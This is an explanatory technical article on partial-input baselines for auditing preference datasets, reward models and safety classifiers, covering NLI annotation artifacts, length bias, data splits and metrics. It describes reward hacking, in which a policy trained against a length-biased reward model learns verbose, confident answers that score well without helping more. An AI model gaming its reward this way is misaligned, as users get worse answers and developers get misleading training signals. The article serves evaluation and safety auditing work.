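# Partial-input baselines for auditing reward models and safety classifiers

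## What a partial-input baseline is and where the method came from

A partial-input baseline is a machine-learning model that predicts the label of each example in a dataset from only part of that example. The part might be the length of a text, a few stock phrases, or one of the two sentences that the task requires. Researchers use these baselines to audit datasets. If a model that never receives the question can predict which answer people preferred, then predicting the labels doesn't require doing the intended task, and a high score on the dataset is weaker evidence of ability at that task than it seems.

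The method took its present form in 2018, in research on whether computers can tell if one sentence follows from another. It now matters for reward models, which help train language models, and for safety classifiers, which screen language models' inputs and outputs. Both learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up anything that happens to predict the label.

### Reward models and safety classifiers

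A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is with a single number. Given the prompt "Which planet is the largest?", it might score "Jupiter" at 2.1 and "Saturn" at −0.4. Developers usually train it on preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person (or sometimes another model) has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which the developer adds a small layer to a language model to turn the model's final internal state into a score.

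Most reward models link scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and P is the probability that a judge prefers y₁. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The planet scores differ by 2.5, which gives about 0.92. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

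The developer trains the model to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This loss doesn't depend on why the annotator chose a response, so if the chosen response is usually the longer one, a model can lower its loss by scoring length rather than quality.

A safety classifier, which many papers call a guard model, takes a prompt, or a prompt with its response, and outputs a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and names a category of harm. The developers wrote matched pairs of prompts, such as the unsafe "How to make a bomb" and the safe "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

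Safety datasets have two kinds of labels. Prompt labels mark whether the request is harmful, and response labels mark whether the answer is harmful. For example, when a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the assistant declines, the prompt is labeled harmful and the response harmless.

### Why a predictable label is a problem

During training, the language model, which researchers call the policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. If the scores partly track length, the policy is rewarded partly for length rather than quality. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. Here the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, but that no longer matches what users want. The results include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well but help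 no more than shorter ones.

*Reward Bias Substitution*, in a review of earlier experiments, reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that training on human feedback dramatically amplifies even a slight skew. But it is no longer safe to assume that a reward model favours longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models of different ages. An older one, built on the language model DeBERTa, favoured long correct answers over wrong ones at a high rate, but did no better than chance when the answers had their normal length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalised long answers, sometimes so much that a short wrong answer beat a correct one.

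Safety classifiers can also provide feedback for training a language model, and Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard this way. If a classifier had learned to react to particular words, training would pass that bias on to the language model.

In evaluation, partial-input shortcuts make it unclear what a score measures. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which a model gets a video and two descriptions of the emotions in it, and must predict which description a human annotator preferred. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, using only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the systems that wrote them. It scored 65.8 on weighted F1, which combines performance on the two possible answers. A fine-tuned audio-visual model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.8, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The regression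 had the advantage of seeing the system names, which the larger models were not given. But a simple word-counting classifier could recover those names from the descriptions with 99.5% accuracy, so the information was available to any model that read the text. Yang and colleagues note that the descriptions may well carry emotional information, but that a model can reach the current scores without checking either description against the video.

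### The hypothesis-only studies of 2018

The method comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction) given the premise. To build large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

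One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus reads, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the contradiction, the worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Even without the premise, the word "not" is a decent clue to the label. The worker's neutral sentence added a purpose (she sells the sticks to provide for her family), and the entailed sentence dropped details, turning a woman and two men into "at least three people". Negation, added purposes and dropped details recur across the corpus in sentences with these same labels.

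Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such clues predict the label. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

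Much of the signal came from simple cues in word choice and length. Negations pointed to contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens, counting both words and punctuation marks, were neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions given to workers. The worked example in the SNLI guidelines changed dogs running through a field into animals outdoors, and workers seem to have copied this kind of substitution.

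Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts. More generally, an artifact is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the label but is not part of the intended task. It does not make any single example wrong. The contradiction about the bamboo sticks is valid, but across the dataset "not" appears too often under one label. Reading examples one at a time is therefore a poor way to find artifacts.

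The same study tried to estimate how much the artifacts had inflated published results. It split the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The strongest of three full-input models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this but does not prove it, since examples with uninformative hypotheses could be harder for other reasons too. The full-input model also got 72.7% of the hard examples right, so it must have used a good deal of information that the hypothesis-only classifier did not.

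Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network. They reasoned that genuine inference should depend on both sentences. They had a precedent in the Story Cloze task, where a system must pick the right ending for a four-sentence story. A year earlier, Schwartz and colleagues had achieved the best results of the time on that task with a linear classifier that used the writing style of the endings and none of the story.

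| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Commonest label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
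| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The largest relative gains came where workers had written the hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues found no general rule linking how a dataset was built to how vulnerable it was to this baseline. On SPR, where workers did not write the hypotheses, the model even beat the best published result of 80.6%. Raw accuracy can mislead, since the model's 85.3% on ADD-1 is no better than always guessing the most common label.

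### The procedure

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the method in four steps. The steps below apply it to preference pairs, with response length as the suspected shortcut.

1. Choose the slice, meaning the part of the input, or the features computed from it, that the baseline may see. In this case it is the word counts of the two responses.
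2. Reduce every example in the training set and the test set to that slice. Each pair becomes two numbers and a label, and the prompt and the wording disappear.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test that model on the reduced test set.

"From scratch" here means that the model has not already trained on the full examples, though it can have had general pretraining. Feng and colleagues built their hypothesis-only model on BERT, a pretrained language model, and it reached 70.1% on SNLI. A high score means that the dataset is, in their word, "cheatable", but a low score does not show that it isn't.

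Many current benchmarks come with a test set and no training set. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) adapts the procedure to them with cross-validation. The auditor divides the test set into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been tested. The paper's benchmarks ask about images and videos, and the slice is everything except the visual input. On two of them, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the text-only model Qwen2-7B scored 17.9 and 13.1 points higher with this training than without it. Step three contributes this gain because a model without the training can use general knowledge to answer a question but hasn't learned the patterns of the particular dataset.

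### Input ablation

A partial-input baseline tests a dataset by training a model on only part of each example. Input ablation requires no new training and instead tests a model that has already learned from full examples. The auditor deletes part of the model's input and checks whether it still gives the right answers.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why partial-input baselines and input ablations are not interchangeable. Suppose each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂. A partial-input baseline trains and tests a model on x₂ alone. An input ablation trains a model on x₁ and x₂ together, then tests it on x₂ alone. If the ablated model's answers change, it may have needed x₁, or the truncated input may merely be unlike anything in its training data. Elazar and colleagues therefore replace the missing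 part with the corresponding part of another example, so that the model still gets a complete input.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, published in October 2026, fine-tuned safety classifiers on prompts with full responses, then withheld the responses at test time. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on average precision, where 1 is perfect, so the prompt carries at least that much information about the label. This test was an ablation. A partial-input baseline would require training a classifier on prompts alone, and that classifier might extract more information because it would be used to inputs without responses.

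Partial-input baselines have more than one name in the literature. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, calls experiments that train models on incomplete inputs "dataset ablations."

### Artifacts and shortcuts

A shortcut is a trained model's reliance on an artifact, which is a property of the dataset. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The artifact was that stars in the training pictures always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned a shortcut, using position and ignoring shape. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout could not reveal this, because it still did well on them. The shortcut showed only when the experimenters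 moved the shapes around and the network did no better than guessing.

Whether a feature is an artifact depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) marks some input features as relevant to the task and calls a correlation between the label and any other feature spurious, however strong it is. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their anatomy, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat. Similarly, someone auditing a reward model for factual accuracy can treat length in preference data as an artifact, while someone who wants to reward thoroughness has to accept that some of the correlation between length and preference is legitimate.

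A successful partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains an artifact, but not whether a model trained on the full input relies on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested a model trained on the full SNLI examples, artifacts included. They rewrote premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer, but theirs usually switched to the new correct one. They concluded that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". Elazar and colleagues tested more models on ten datasets and found that some did rely on part of the input, and that how much they did so depended mainly on the data.

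## Choosing which part of the input to show

A partial-input baseline can find artifacts only in the part of the input it receives. The choice of part also affects how to interpret a high score, because some parts should predict the label. People reject rude or garbled answers whatever the prompt, so a baseline can learn to predict those rejections without seeing the prompt. For example, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that toxic responses were more often the rejected ones. That pattern reflects a real preference, so it should stay in the dataset.

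The signal in one part of the input is legitimate if it would remain in a dataset without any quirks of collection or labelling. Any signal beyond that is an artifact. The auditor has to judge this separately for each part of the input.

### Slices of the response

The crudest partial input is the length of the response, or the two lengths in a preference pair. It tests whether length alone can predict the label. Some of that signal can be legitimate, since a two-line answer to a request for a detailed plan is probably poor, and a model's solution to a maths problem may be long because its reasoning went wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used three length features to predict whether a small language model had solved grade-school maths problems, and got an AUROC of 0.687. AUROC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct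 answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Part of that 0.687 was probably an artifact, because the experiment stopped every answer at 224 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many answers marked wrong had been cut off before they finished. When Kirin repeated the experiment on new problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable result were correct. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) got only 0.566 from length on a broader mix of 20 benchmarks.

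An auditor can test whether style predicts the label by giving the baseline only a handful of surface features, such as list items, negations and hedging words. If the baseline is a simple regression, the auditor can also see which features matter. Whether a hedge is legitimate evidence depends on what the labels are for. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) contrast "I believe the answer is 4" with a bare "4". A tool that estimates confidence should use this difference, but a reward model for factual accuracy shouldn't, because it would then favour wrong answers that are worded confidently.

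A bag of words gives the baseline every word in the response but not their order. It can reveal cues that the auditor never thought to count, as the fastText classifier did on SNLI. Vocabulary also carries a lot of legitimate signal, including insults, the names of dangerous chemicals and sometimes the correct answer. But "Jupiter is larger than Saturn" and "Saturn is larger than Jupiter" contain the same words, so this baseline can't tell which is true.

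Showing only the opening tokens tests whether the start of a response is enough to predict the label. Refusals usually appear there, and when the label is response harm, an opening refusal is real evidence that the response is harmless. Preference labels may also be predictable from an early portion. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models trained on responses cut to half their tokens did about as well as models trained on full responses.

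After any cut, the auditor should check what the remaining text reveals. Kirin cut answers to logic questions just before the line giving the final answer, hoping to predict success before the model had settled on an answer. But in 56% of one set of answers, the remaining reasoning already stated the correct conclusion. For step-by-step solutions, cutting by the role of each part can make more sense than cutting by token count. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. It used these cuts to test trained reward models, but the same cuts can define the inputs for a new baseline.

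Of the inputs that leave out the prompt, the whole response contains the most information. Showing it alone tests whether a model needs the prompt to predict the label. Much of the signal it uses may be legitimate, such as fluency, courtesy, consistency, and factual claims that a reader could check without knowing the question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prompt-free reward" for the part of a score that depends only on the response. The paper explains that different examples in a preference dataset usually contain different responses, so a reward model can widen the gap between chosen and rejected without using the prompt. Ordinary training therefore does little to stop the model from relying on the prompt-free reward.

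A response can reveal the prompt even when the prompt is removed. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" leaves little doubt about what the user asked. A high score from a baseline given whole responses is therefore much harder to interpret than the same score from one given only their length, though the length baseline will miss far more shortcuts.

### The prompt and the metadata

Showing only the prompt tests whether the request alone determines the label. How much the prompt can legitimately reveal about the label depends almost entirely on the label's form.

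Metadata means facts recorded alongside the text, such as which model wrote the response, who labelled it, or which benchmark the question came from. Showing a baseline the source model's name tests whether it can predict the label from that model's reputation. Some of this signal is legitimate, because stronger models write better answers on average. But developers normally withhold the name from reward models. Xiao and colleagues explain that a response shouldn't earn reward merely because it comes from a model that is usually right.

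Withholding the name doesn't fully hide the source, as the word-counting classifier on EmoPrefer showed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on.

Showing the model only the annotator's identity tests whether the label depends on who gave it. This dependence is legitimate if the dataset is meant to record personal taste, but if the label is supposed to follow a written safety policy, it suggests that annotators read the policy differently.

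### Why the prompt alone scores 50% on preference pairs

Suppose an auditor trains a reward model that sees only the prompt. Its score for a response y to a prompt x can't depend on y, so it has the form r(x, y) = c(x). Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(c(x) − c(x)) = σ(0) = 0.5

This holds for every function c and every dataset, so neither the loss nor the accuracy gives any information about the data. The loss stays at −log 0.5, about 0.693 per pair, and training can't lower it. Every pair is a tie, so accuracy depends only on how the evaluation script handles ties. It is 50% if a tie counts as half, 0% if the chosen response must score strictly higher, and 100% if equality is enough.

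The same cancellation happens inside a full reward model. Its score can be written as a sum of three terms:

r(x, y) = c(x) + q(y) + m(x, y)

Here c depends on the prompt alone, q on the response alone (this is Mao and colleagues' prompt-free reward), and m on how the two fit together. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt leaves:

q(y₁) − q(y₂) + m(x, y₁) − m(x, y₂)

The term c has disappeared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, states this result as a lemma and treats it as well known. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes from this that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 2.1 on one prompt and 1.5 on another doesn't mean that the first response is better.

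The result doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. If the auditor has shuffled the order of the responses, a classifier that reads only the prompt and guesses "first" or "second" will do no better than chance, because the prompt contains no information about where the chosen response appears. But if the dataset always lists the chosen response first, a classifier that always guesses "first" gets 100%. Kirin reports a related error in earlier work, where a pairwise scorer had learned to prefer the first position and the test always put the better answer there. The fix was to score the difference between the two responses' features with no constant term, so that swapping the responses flips the sign of the score.

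Anything else that both responses share also cancels out. If one annotator judged the pair, the annotator's identity alone can't predict which response was preferred, and neither can the date or the topic. The source model usually differs between the two responses, so it remains informative.

The prompt can still matter in combination with the response, through the term m. Suppose annotators favour long answers to coding questions and short answers to casual ones. A baseline given only the lengths might score close to 50% because the two preferences offset each other, and one given only the prompt would score exactly 50%. A baseline given both the lengths and the type of prompt would detect the pattern.

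### What the prompt predicts when each response has its own label

Many datasets label each response on its own, as correct or incorrect, harmful or harmless, or with a rating from 1 to 5. There is no second response to subtract, so c(x) does not cancel, and it can be large because some prompts are harder or riskier than others.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to predict whether another model, Llama3.1-8B, had answered multiple-choice MMLU questions correctly. One version of the predictor saw only the question, another also saw the letter of the chosen answer, and a third saw the full response. Each version was trained separately on the part of the input it saw, so these are true partial-input baselines. They trained each version once on Llama3.1-8B's own record of right and wrong answers, and once on the pooled records of eight models.

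| What the predictor sees | AUROC, own record | AUROC, eight models | Accuracy, own record (%) | Accuracy, eight models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 | 79.2 | 82.0 |

Given only the question, the predictor gets about two-thirds of the way from chance to the full-input AUROC, or slightly further with the pooled records. It can't check an answer it never sees, so it has learned which kinds of question the model tends to fail. Pooling helps because models tend to fail the same kinds. AUROC is a safer measure than accuracy here because always predicting "correct" gives high accuracy when the model is usually right.

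A company can legitimately use this signal to decide which questions are hard enough to send to a more expensive model, but the signal is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. If someone presents 0.857 as evidence that a classifier can tell right answers from wrong ones, the right baseline is the 0.735 from the question alone, not 0.5.

Ratings can also be partly predicted from the prompt alone. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which four language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates every answer from 1 to 10. A classifier given only 55 linguistic features of the prompt, such as the rates of different parts of speech, separated prompts in the top quarter for average rating from those in the bottom quarter with an AUROC of 0.799. This figure overstates how predictable a single rating is, because the comparison leaves out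 the middle half of the prompts and averages four ratings. If a developer turned these ratings into preference pairs by comparing answers to the same prompt, the prompt's direct contribution would cancel out. The prompt still contributes to harm labels on responses, because a dangerous request is more likely to draw a dangerous answer.

Comparing responses to the same prompt also measures how well a predictor performs beyond recognizing question difficulty. Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio to predict whether a response is correct, and it reached an AUROC of 0.863 across all questions. They then took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others hadn't, and compared responses only within each question. The average AUROC within a question was 0.726. They point out that a predictor that can't see the response would get 0.5 on this test, because it must give every answer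 to a question the same score.

That argument has a gap, because Pinocchio also receives the name of the model that wrote the response, which differs between answers. Hayes and colleagues closed that gap by swapping answers between names, and the score still followed the answer's correctness at 0.705. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that correctness predictors did much worse on comparisons between attempts at the same question.

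Metadata can also indicate difficulty. In Pinocchio's test set, models answered 17% of questions correctly on one benchmark (HLE) and 88% on another (MMMU), so the benchmark's name alone is a useful clue. Pinocchio scored 0.850 without the model's name and 0.813 with neither the model's name nor the benchmark's.

### Matching slices to labels

When a label applies only to the prompt, the whole prompt is the full input, and a model that reads it is doing the intended task. The auditor therefore has to show the baseline only the prompt's length, its individual words or its opening. If the dataset also stores a response, the response alone is another useful partial input.

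| Label | Informative slices | Slices that can't inform | Legitimate signal to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Lengths, surface features, words, openings, whole responses, source models | Prompt alone; annotator alone | Rude, garbled or incoherent responses lose; stronger models win more often |
| Correctness of one response | Question alone, any slice of the response, source model, benchmark name | None by construction | Hard questions get more wrong answers |
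| Rating of one response | Prompt alone, any slice of the response, source model, annotator | None by construction | Hard prompts get lower ratings; poor writing does too |
| Harm of one response | Prompt alone, opening tokens, whole response, source model | None by construction | Risky prompts draw more harmful answers; refusals are mostly harmless |
| Harm of the prompt | Length, words or opening of the prompt; the response alone | Whole prompt, which is the full input | Dangerous topics have their own vocabulary; models refuse more harmful requests |

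Before training a baseline, the auditor should write down how well each slice of the input should predict the label if the data are sound, and why. Feng and colleagues describe a partial-input baseline as hypothesis testing, where the auditor proposes a trivial way to solve the dataset and checks whether it works. Without a prior expectation, almost any result is easy to explain away. For example, an auditor who finds that length predicts 62% of preferences can decide afterwards that good answers are naturally longer.

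An entry for a dataset about factual accuracy might read: "Length only, 50 to 55%, because a few very short answers will leave out the fact." The numbers will be rough, especially for rich slices. Asking a few people to judge a sample from the slice alone can improve them. People who see two responses without the prompt can pick out the garbled one, but they are unlikely to know that the response with more bullet points usually wins in this dataset.

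## Fitting the baseline and judging its score

After choosing a slice, an auditor has to pick a model to train on it, split the data into training and test sets, work out what score chance would give, and choose a metric. Mistakes in these steps can produce a high score on data with no artifact or hide a real one.

### Choosing the model

The simplest baseline is a rule with one feature, such as "the longer response wins". The auditor only has to set its direction, and should do that on the training data, because in some datasets the shorter response wins more often. The score is easy to interpret, since 62% means that the longer response won 62% of the time. But the rule treats a response that is 3 words longer the same as one that is 300 words longer, and it can't combine length with other features.

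Logistic regression can do both. For a preference pair it has the form

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(w · (φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)))

where φ(y) is the list of features of response y and w holds one weight per feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward model's score. When each response has its own label, the regression uses φ(y) directly and adds a constant.

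*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 benchmarks, including the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, with a logistic regression on six surface features such as word count, negations and hedging words. On MedHallu, which pairs correct medical answers with hallucinated ones, word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.710, and adding the other five features raised it to 0.821.

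The weights show which features the regression relies on, provided the auditor has put the features on a common scale. When two features overlap, as word count and number of list items do, the regression can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. A safer test is to remove a whole group of related features, refit, and measure how far the score falls. On VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Namjoo and colleagues found that removing the length-related features lowered the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.503, while removing negations or hedges made no difference.

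A fine-tuned language model can also use word order, phrasing and cues that the auditor did not think to list. The gain may be modest. In the hypothesis-only tests on SNLI, BERT beat the bag-of-words classifier by only about three points. The larger model is also slower and harder to interpret. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* used both a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The forest trained in seconds on an ordinary processor, while Qwen2-7B needed about 36 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. The forest also showed that nearly all the signal in questions about an object's size came from the average size of that kind of object in the training data.

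Testing the same language model before it trains on the slice shows how much of its score comes from general knowledge. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level knowledge, without the images. Training Qwen2-7B on the text of other MMMU questions didn't raise its score, which was 34.2 before and 33.6 after. So correct answers on MMMU without the images probably come mostly from knowledge. The comparison can also distinguish benchmarks with similar scores before training. Qwen2-7B began at 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

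It makes sense to try the models in this order and keep all the results. A stronger model might extract more from the same slice, so a baseline's score is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on how predictable the labels are from that slice. If the auditor also wants a full-input score for comparison, it should come from the same kind of model trained on the same examples. Otherwise the gap between the scores reflects differences in the model or training data as well as the missing text.

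### Splitting the data

A random split can put closely related examples in both the training and test sets. The baseline can then score well by memorizing examples, without learning any general pattern.

The dataset in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. Seven language models answered each of about 6,000 prompts, and 1,535 of the responses were harmful. Only 159 prompts drew a harmful response from exactly one model, so about 90% of the harmful responses share a prompt with at least one other harmful response. Under a random split, a prompt-only baseline could often repeat the label that a test prompt had in training. Mishra and colleagues prevented this by keeping each prompt and all its responses in either the training set or the test set.

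Similar prompts can cause the same problem as identical ones. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a text to hijack a language model. Many of the prompts came from shared templates. The classifier was 100% accurate on a randomly held-out tenth of the data, but its accuracy fell to 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types absent from training.

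The source of an example can also reveal its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained classifiers on the internal states of language models processing them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when one whole dataset was held out at a time. The gap arose partly because six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could predict the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. But even on five datasets with a real mixture of labels, the gap in accuracy between the two evaluation methods averaged 12.5 points.

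Annotators also leave traces in the data they write. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied datasets in which crowd workers wrote the questions. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and one of them wrote 24%. When Geva and colleagues held out five less productive writers at a time, accuracy on those writers' questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size.

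Those writers may simply have written harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by holding out the most productive writers' questions, one writer at a time, and then moving 10 to 30% of the held-out questions into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, whereas it should have changed little if the questions were merely hard. The same treatment had almost no effect on MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and 400,000 examples.

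These studies used models given the full input, but a partial-input baseline has the same weakness. The random forest on VSI-Bench scored 43.0 with random folds and 38.8 when all questions about a scene stayed in the same fold. Guessing the most frequent answers scored 34.0, so nearly half of the forest's apparent lead came from scenes that appeared in both training and test data.

The auditor should therefore keep all examples that share a prompt, template, source or annotator on the same side of the split. If this links almost the whole dataset into one group, as can happen when every annotator works on many prompts, the auditor can instead make separate splits by prompt, by source and by annotator.

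A second score is also worth computing, on a split that keeps the training and test prompts separate but mixes sources and annotators. If one prolific annotator always prefers bullet points, a reward model trained on the whole dataset can learn this artifact, but a split by annotator may hide it. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the predictability is specific to particular annotators or sources.

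Data preparation can also cause leakage. The auditor should use only the training set to choose features, put them on a common scale and set decision thresholds.

### Finding the chance level

Chance is 50% only when the two labels are equally common. In Namjoo and colleagues' audit of OpenBookQA, each answer option had its own label, and three in four options were wrong. Their regression reached 75.0% accuracy, the same as predicting that every option was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.542, so the features carried a little information that accuracy didn't show.

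Even with the right reference point, a baseline can beat chance by luck. A permutation test measures how often that happens:

1. Shuffle the labels to break any link between them and the slice. For preference pairs, this means swapping "chosen" and "rejected" at random.
2. Refit the baseline on the shuffled data, with the same splits and the same procedure for choosing features and settings.
3. Record the score, and repeat the process B times.
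4. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

The 1 in the numerator counts the real data as one of the arrangements, so p is never zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p is about 0.0001. If several pairs share a prompt, the auditor should swap all of them together or leave them all alone, because their labels may not be independent.

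The shuffled scores also show how much AUROC varies by chance at a given sample size. On RTE, an inference dataset from which Namjoo and colleagues tested 277 texts, the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.046, so an AUROC of 0.56 could easily arise by chance. On MedHallu, with 20,000 texts, the standard deviation was 0.005, so 0.56 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

In a large dataset, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the six features gave an AUROC of only 0.509, with p = 0.021. The auditor should treat a low p-value as evidence that some signal exists, and judge the signal's importance by the size of the score.

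Refitting a logistic regression 10,000 times takes little time, but the same test with a fine-tuned language model would take 250 days at 36 minutes a run. The auditor can instead keep the trained model fixed and shuffle only the test labels, which works when the test set was not used in training.

Luck becomes a bigger problem when an auditor tries many slices. Among 20 useless features, one will on average pass a test at the 5% level. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) faced this problem on a large scale in *UNMASK*, where a language model proposed simple true-or-false rules about a text. They tested each rule against each label with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a distribution at least that uneven if the rule and the label were unrelated. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the rules that pass, and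 required each rule to pass again on held-out data. They used this procedure on the preference pairs of RewardBench 2 and on ordinary text classification.

A correction works only if it covers every comparison the auditor ran, including unreported ones. Chandrahas (2026) makes this point in *evalci*, which presents a software library of such tests. The library also offers the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding.

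### Choosing the metric

Accuracy is a good metric for preference pairs in shuffled order, where chance is 50%, but a poor one when harmful examples are rare. Only 3.66% of the responses in Mishra and colleagues' dataset are harmful, so a classifier that always answers "safe" is 96.3% accurate even though it misses every harmful response.

AUROC gives a classifier no credit for always choosing the common answer, but it can still make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose a baseline flags 80% of harmful responses and 10% of safe ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Among 10,000 responses with 366 harmful ones, it would flag 293 harmful responses and 963 safe ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it is based on pairs of one harmful and one safe response, so it doesn't depend on how many safe responses there are.

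Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 23%. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, here 80%. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall and usually reduces precision. The precision-recall curve shows this trade-off, and the area under the curve (AUPRC) summarizes it in one number. Average precision is a common way to calculate that area.

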